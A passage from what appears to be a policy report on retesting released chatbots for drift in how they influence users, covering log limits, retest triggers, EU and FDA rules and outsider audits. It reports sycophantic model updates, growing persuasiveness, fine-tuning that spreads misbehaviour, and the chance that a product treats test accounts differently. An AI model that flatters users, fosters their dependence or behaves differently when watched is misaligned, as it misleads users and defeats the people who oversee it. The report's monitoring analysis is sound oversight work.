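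Sharma and colleagues think their figures for users who adopted false beliefs or acted against their values are probably too low, because users may not notice the harm or may not return to the chat to report it. False positives could instead make the figures too high. People would have to check random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations from each version to estimate both kinds of error. Privacy limits such checks. For example, Anthropic's staff manually checked the sycophancy classifier only on conversations users had shared through the feedback button.

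An average can also hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users who were susceptible in the simulated-feedback experiments. Suppose the rate of harmful replies doubles from 1% to 2% in a group that sends 2% of messages and stays at 0.08% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Developers might not notice this increase, because Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Developers can track vulnerable users separately, but if they identify these users by what they say in the chat, a warmer model that gets more people to confide will change who is in the group.

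### What the logs leave out

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether to leave her job, Claude encourages her, and she replies that she will resign tomorrow. A developer can't tell from the log whether she had already made up her mind, whether she actually resigned, or whether she would have done the same without Claude, perhaps on her brother's advice. Without this information, the developer can't measure Claude's influence on her.

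Some users report what they did with an AI's help. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But they analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals. It acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they have received its advice.

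*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, in The New York Times, reports that researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Surveys can measure outcomes that logs miss, but this pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may turn to ChatGPT more often. Separating these two explanations takes a randomized trial, which could include the same surveys.

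### Access and data donation

Only the developer has the full logs, and even its samples can be incomplete. OpenAI's replay study left out temporary chats, business accounts and people who don't allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Someone who hides an intense attachment in temporary chats would not appear in its figures. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other companies could measure the same things, but outsiders can't do so without access to the logs.

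Users can give researchers their conversations instead. According to OpenAI, WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through newer models, their estimates differed from the rates in live use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An outside group could use such data to look for a large change in a model's behaviour, but would probably miss a 50% increase in the rate of a behaviour.

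People can also donate their existing chat histories, as the 18 people behind the *DelusionEval* conversations did. A donated history can show how one person's conversations developed over months and across several model versions. With donors' permission, researchers can also ask what they believed before the conversations and what they did afterwards, though their memories may be unreliable. But people who donate may have had unusually bad experiences, or may delete their most embarrassing chats before donating. Donated chats are therefore better for finding out how harm develops than for estimating how common it is. They also contain private information about other people who never agreed to take part.

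## When should a released system be tested again, and by whom?

A trial large enough to detect a 2-point drift would cost about £20,000 and take weeks, so no developer will run one after every edit to a chatbot. A company or regulator can schedule tests in advance, require them after certain kinds of change, or wait for a warning sign such as a run of complaints. Each of these rules would have missed some past changes to real products.

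### Calendar, change or warning

A test on a fixed date works even if nobody has noticed a change, so it suits slow processes, such as a router that learns continuously or a memory that fills up over months. But it can miss a change that is reversed before the next test. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for about five days, so a test on one random day per quarter would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of falling within those days. If a harmful version stays in use, a quarterly test begins about six weeks after its release on average.

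Testing after a change can be done before anyone uses the new version, but it only works for changes that someone has listed and that arrive in distinct steps. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. At that rate, a company would make 1,752 releases a year, and running a £20,000 trial of each would cost about £35 million.

Warning signs include an alarm from a control chart, a rise in the rate of harmful replies in live traffic, and reports from users. They help testers spend money where trouble is likely and can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. But they appear only after users have been exposed to the faulty version, and user reports miss influence that people enjoy.

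| Change | Test every three months | Test after a listed change | Test after a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model with a new name | Late | Yes | Sometimes |
| New weights under the old name | Only if the version is still in use | If the list includes unnamed updates | Yes, once people notice |
| Edited system prompt | Only if the edit is still in use | If the edit goes through review | If the replies look odd |
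| Reasoning shortened or switched off | Late | If the list includes run-time settings | Only if someone samples that setting |
| Memory of a user builds up | If testers use accounts with long histories | No | Rarely |
| Continuous training on feedback | Yes | No clear moment to test | If the answers shift enough |
| A stranger fine-tunes a downloaded model | No | No | Only if the harm becomes public |

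The May 2025 edit to Grok shows another weakness of rules that require retesting when a system changes. According to xAI, whoever made the edit got around the company's review process, and a person who skips the review will skip the test too.

### Why model names and training compute are poor triggers

Names and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) appeal to rule-makers because they are easy to check. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

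Fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour with far less. Training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves N the same, so only the tokens matter. The dangerous answers about extreme sports that made models misbehave on unrelated questions came in sets of 1,000. If each example had 500 tokens and the base model had learned from 10 trillion, one pass through the set would use a twenty-millionth of the original compute.

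Editing a system prompt or switching on memory uses no training compute, yet in the e-book experiment an added instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. A change to the reward signals is just as hard to detect from outside, because the training run may take as long as the previous one and the product may keep its name. GPT-4o kept the same name from August 2024 to March 2025 but became 3.5 points more persuasive when instructed to persuade.

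A trigger for influence tests should list the parts of a system that can change how it treats people: weights, reward signals, system prompt, memory, run-time settings, routing, tools, and whether the system may start a conversation. Compute thresholds were designed mainly to identify models with dangerous general abilities, and they are a reasonable first guess for that purpose. Most edits to the listed parts will be trivial, so a developer could run inexpensive automated tests after every edit and reserve human trials for edits that shift the system's answers or whose effects tests of answers would reveal little about, such as a new kind of memory.

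### What European law requires

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, even if they are established elsewhere (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or the effect, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

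To show that someone would have decided otherwise, an authority needs a comparison with what people do without the technique, which a randomized trial provides. Article 5 makes some influence illegal, whether the system had it at release or gained it later, but doesn't require anyone to run a trial to detect it. The requirement of significant harm also excludes a good deal of influence, probably including steering someone towards a sponsored e-book, however well it works.

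The Act's rules on monitoring systems after release apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. Their providers must follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and influencing how people vote, but not general chatbots or companion apps as such.

These duties are also not yet in force, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the list. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the ban on manipulation in place.

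Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to repeat its conformity assessment, the check required before sale, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

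This definition is better than one based on names or compute, because it could cover an edited prompt or a new reward signal. But the requirements it refers to concern matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. None of them limits how much a system may influence its users, so a hiring tool could gain more influence over recruiters and still comply.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta, which trains AI characters partly on its users' reactions, declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

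ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code requires signatories to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must develop scenarios for each and analyse them with methods that include model evaluations and monitoring after release. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, which fits a covert election campaign better than a companion app that gradually makes lonely people dependent on it.

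According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the Code must go through the risk process before they release a model or significantly update it. They must also revise their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must revise the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code therefore uses all three kinds of trigger. However, each company decides for itself whether a model update is significant, and the six-monthly report need not include a new trial with people.

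### The developers' own thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. The company introduced this level in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so cause severe additional harm. According to a company representative cited in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the evaluations for this risk include human participants.

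The rule for later versions works as follows:

1. Google DeepMind makes a full assessment before a model's first release outside the company.
2. After further training, it compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at features such as size and at scores on general benchmarks, and may add short automated tests for the specific risk.
3. It makes another full assessment if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and if the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

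Comparing a new version with the last fully assessed one, not the most recent one, is a good choice because small gains can add up until they trigger a new assessment. The rule also doesn't depend on what a version is called, since versions built on the same base training count as one model but still get additional tests.

It is less likely to detect the changes that have caused trouble so far. The comparisons typically follow a training run, but editing a prompt or adding a memory feature doesn't involve one. General benchmarks can also miss a change in how a model treats people, as OpenAI's offline tests did in April 2025. The threshold concerns what a model can do for someone who misuses it on a large scale, so a chatbot could become steadily more flattering without approaching that threshold.

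Google DeepMind also decides whether each condition holds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, welcomes several of the changes but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with limited external accountability.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, on 15 April 2025, nine days before the sycophantic GPT-4o update began to reach users. To be a tracked category in the revised framework, a risk must meet several criteria, one of which is that the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

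One argument for this is that opinions usually change slowly, so rivals, journalists and voters have time to respond. Google DeepMind similarly recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But slow harm is also the easiest to overlook without scheduled tests. OpenAI's rules against political campaigning apply to its customers, not to its own updates. The Model Spec does apply to those updates, but in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check whether the model followed it.

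The 2025 versions of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic tests newer models for sycophancy separately, but without a threshold, no particular result would oblige the company to act.

### A precedent from medical software

Software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin can improve as it learns from new images. In the United States, a significant change to such a device would normally require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

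1. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, and what performance the new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

If a change is in the plan, follows the protocol and meets the performance criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another submission and keeps a record. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to work out whether the change needs a new submission, and usually it will. The plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a statute gives the FDA the power to approve the plans.

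A similar plan for a chatbot might allow monthly retraining on users' ratings, cap the weight of those ratings in the reward, and forbid changes to memory. The performance criterion would be a limit on influence drift, and it would reverse the usual burden of proof. An ordinary test looks for evidence that drift exists. Here the developer would have to show that drift is smaller than some limit L:

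$$\hat D + 1.96 \times SE < L$$

where $\hat D$ is the measured drift and SE its standard error. With 1,570 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, SE is about 0.71. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the trial finds a drift of 1 point. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so an ordinary test would report no significant drift and the update could go ahead. Under the plan it would fail, because a drift of more than 2 points remains plausible. A developer that wanted to pass would have a reason to run larger trials, whereas under an ordinary test a small trial helps a bad update through.

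The baseline also matters. If each version only had to stay within 2 points of its predecessor, twelve monthly updates could shift the result by as much as 24 points. An FDA rule prevents similar drift in medical devices. Some manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version authorized before any changes under that plan (webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2025).

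The requirement to assess all changes together would also have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. A plan suits products that are retrained too often for a separate trial each time, because a regulator could approve the procedure and its limits once and then check samples of the output.

Influence is harder to regulate this way than diagnosis, because a biopsy can show whether the skin software was right, but there is no correct amount of influence. Most people would welcome some drift, such as a chatbot becoming better at persuading smokers to quit. The plan would therefore have to name the unwanted outcomes in advance, such as greater certainty in false beliefs or more decisions that users no longer make without the chatbot. It would miss any harms its writers had not thought of. Memory also makes testing harder. A plan can allow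 a device to adapt to a particular clinic or patient, but a chatbot with memory differs for each of millions of users, and no trial could cover all those versions.

The FDA can also refuse to authorize a device, but no American or European authority has to approve a general chatbot before its release. A chatbot developer's change plan would therefore be a promise that the developer could change at will, like the promises OpenAI made after withdrawing its GPT-4o update.

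### Who should pay?

There is no agreed schedule for retesting released systems. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected views from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation and who should be responsible as open questions, and they set no requirements. Workshop participants asked how to monitor sycophancy. Interactions between people and AI also made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

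Objections to frequent trials include cost and delay. One participant complained that organizations can take months to approve even studies exempt from full ethical review. By then, the version to be tested may be gone. Others mentioned the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff.

Cost is a weak objection to repeated testing by a large developer. For a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, four £20,000 trials a year cost less than a fiftieth of a penny per user. Even if adding more countries, long-standing users and vulnerable groups made the programme a hundred times as expensive, it would still cost under 2 pence per user. The same programme could ruin a start-up with 18 employees, so it makes sense to scale the testing duty to the number of users and to how personal the product is. Delay is a more serious problem, but an ethics board could reduce it by approving a standard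 protocol once and requiring only a notification for each new round unless the design changes.

Companies may also prefer not to retest, because a trial that finds harmful drift creates evidence that regulators and people who sue can use. Without a trial, a company can truthfully say it has no such evidence. Rao and colleagues report similar concerns about a lack of incentives to disclose incidents. A voluntary scheme would therefore put the most careful developers at a disadvantage, which is the best argument for making at least some retests compulsory.

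### Who should keep the frozen release version?

A model's weights are cheap to store. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer already has the files and the hardware to run them, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. Few universities could provide the protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups that Google DeepMind recommends for models that reach its manipulation threshold.

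A developer that keeps the only copy of the release version can lose it or quietly improve it, and a tester can't easily prove that this has happened. A cryptographic fingerprint would help. On the day of release, the developer calculates a short code from the weights, system prompt and settings, and deposits it with a regulator. Changing even one weight later would produce a different code. A matching code shows that the stored files are intact, but not that the participants' replies come from them. To check the replies, the tester could save the release version's answers to a set of border inputs, for which a slight change in the model is likely to change the answer, and compare them with answers collected during the trial.

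Some parts can't be frozen this way. A chatbot that searches the web will find different pages next year, and a model that relies on another company's service can change when that company updates it. Researchers can give both versions the same current tools, but they then measure drift only in the model and its instructions, not in the whole product.

Anyone can keep the release version of an open-weight model, but nobody knows what all the current versions are. One workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

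### How much access should outsiders have?

A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, and outsiders currently can't check figures such as OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance. The Code of Practice requires evaluations by independent experts. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, signatories are exempt if their model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The exemption for similar models is risky for influence because it relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with equal scores can affect people differently, especially after one has learned from its users.

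Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Conversations contain private information, weights are valuable, and a published test soon becomes a training target. Participants also told Rao and colleagues that outside evaluations tend to be one-off. A single evaluation can't detect drift.

Outsiders can run a drift trial without the weights or the logs if the developer serves the current and frozen versions through the real product. The trial has to use the real product because GPT-4o behaved very differently through the API. The outside team would recruit the participants, control the random assignment and publish the result, while the developer would keep the files. Topics could stay secret until the trial ends and change from one round to the next. The team would still have to trust the developer not to recognize the test accounts and treat them differently. It could check for this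 by having some participants use their existing accounts and comparing their results with the rest.
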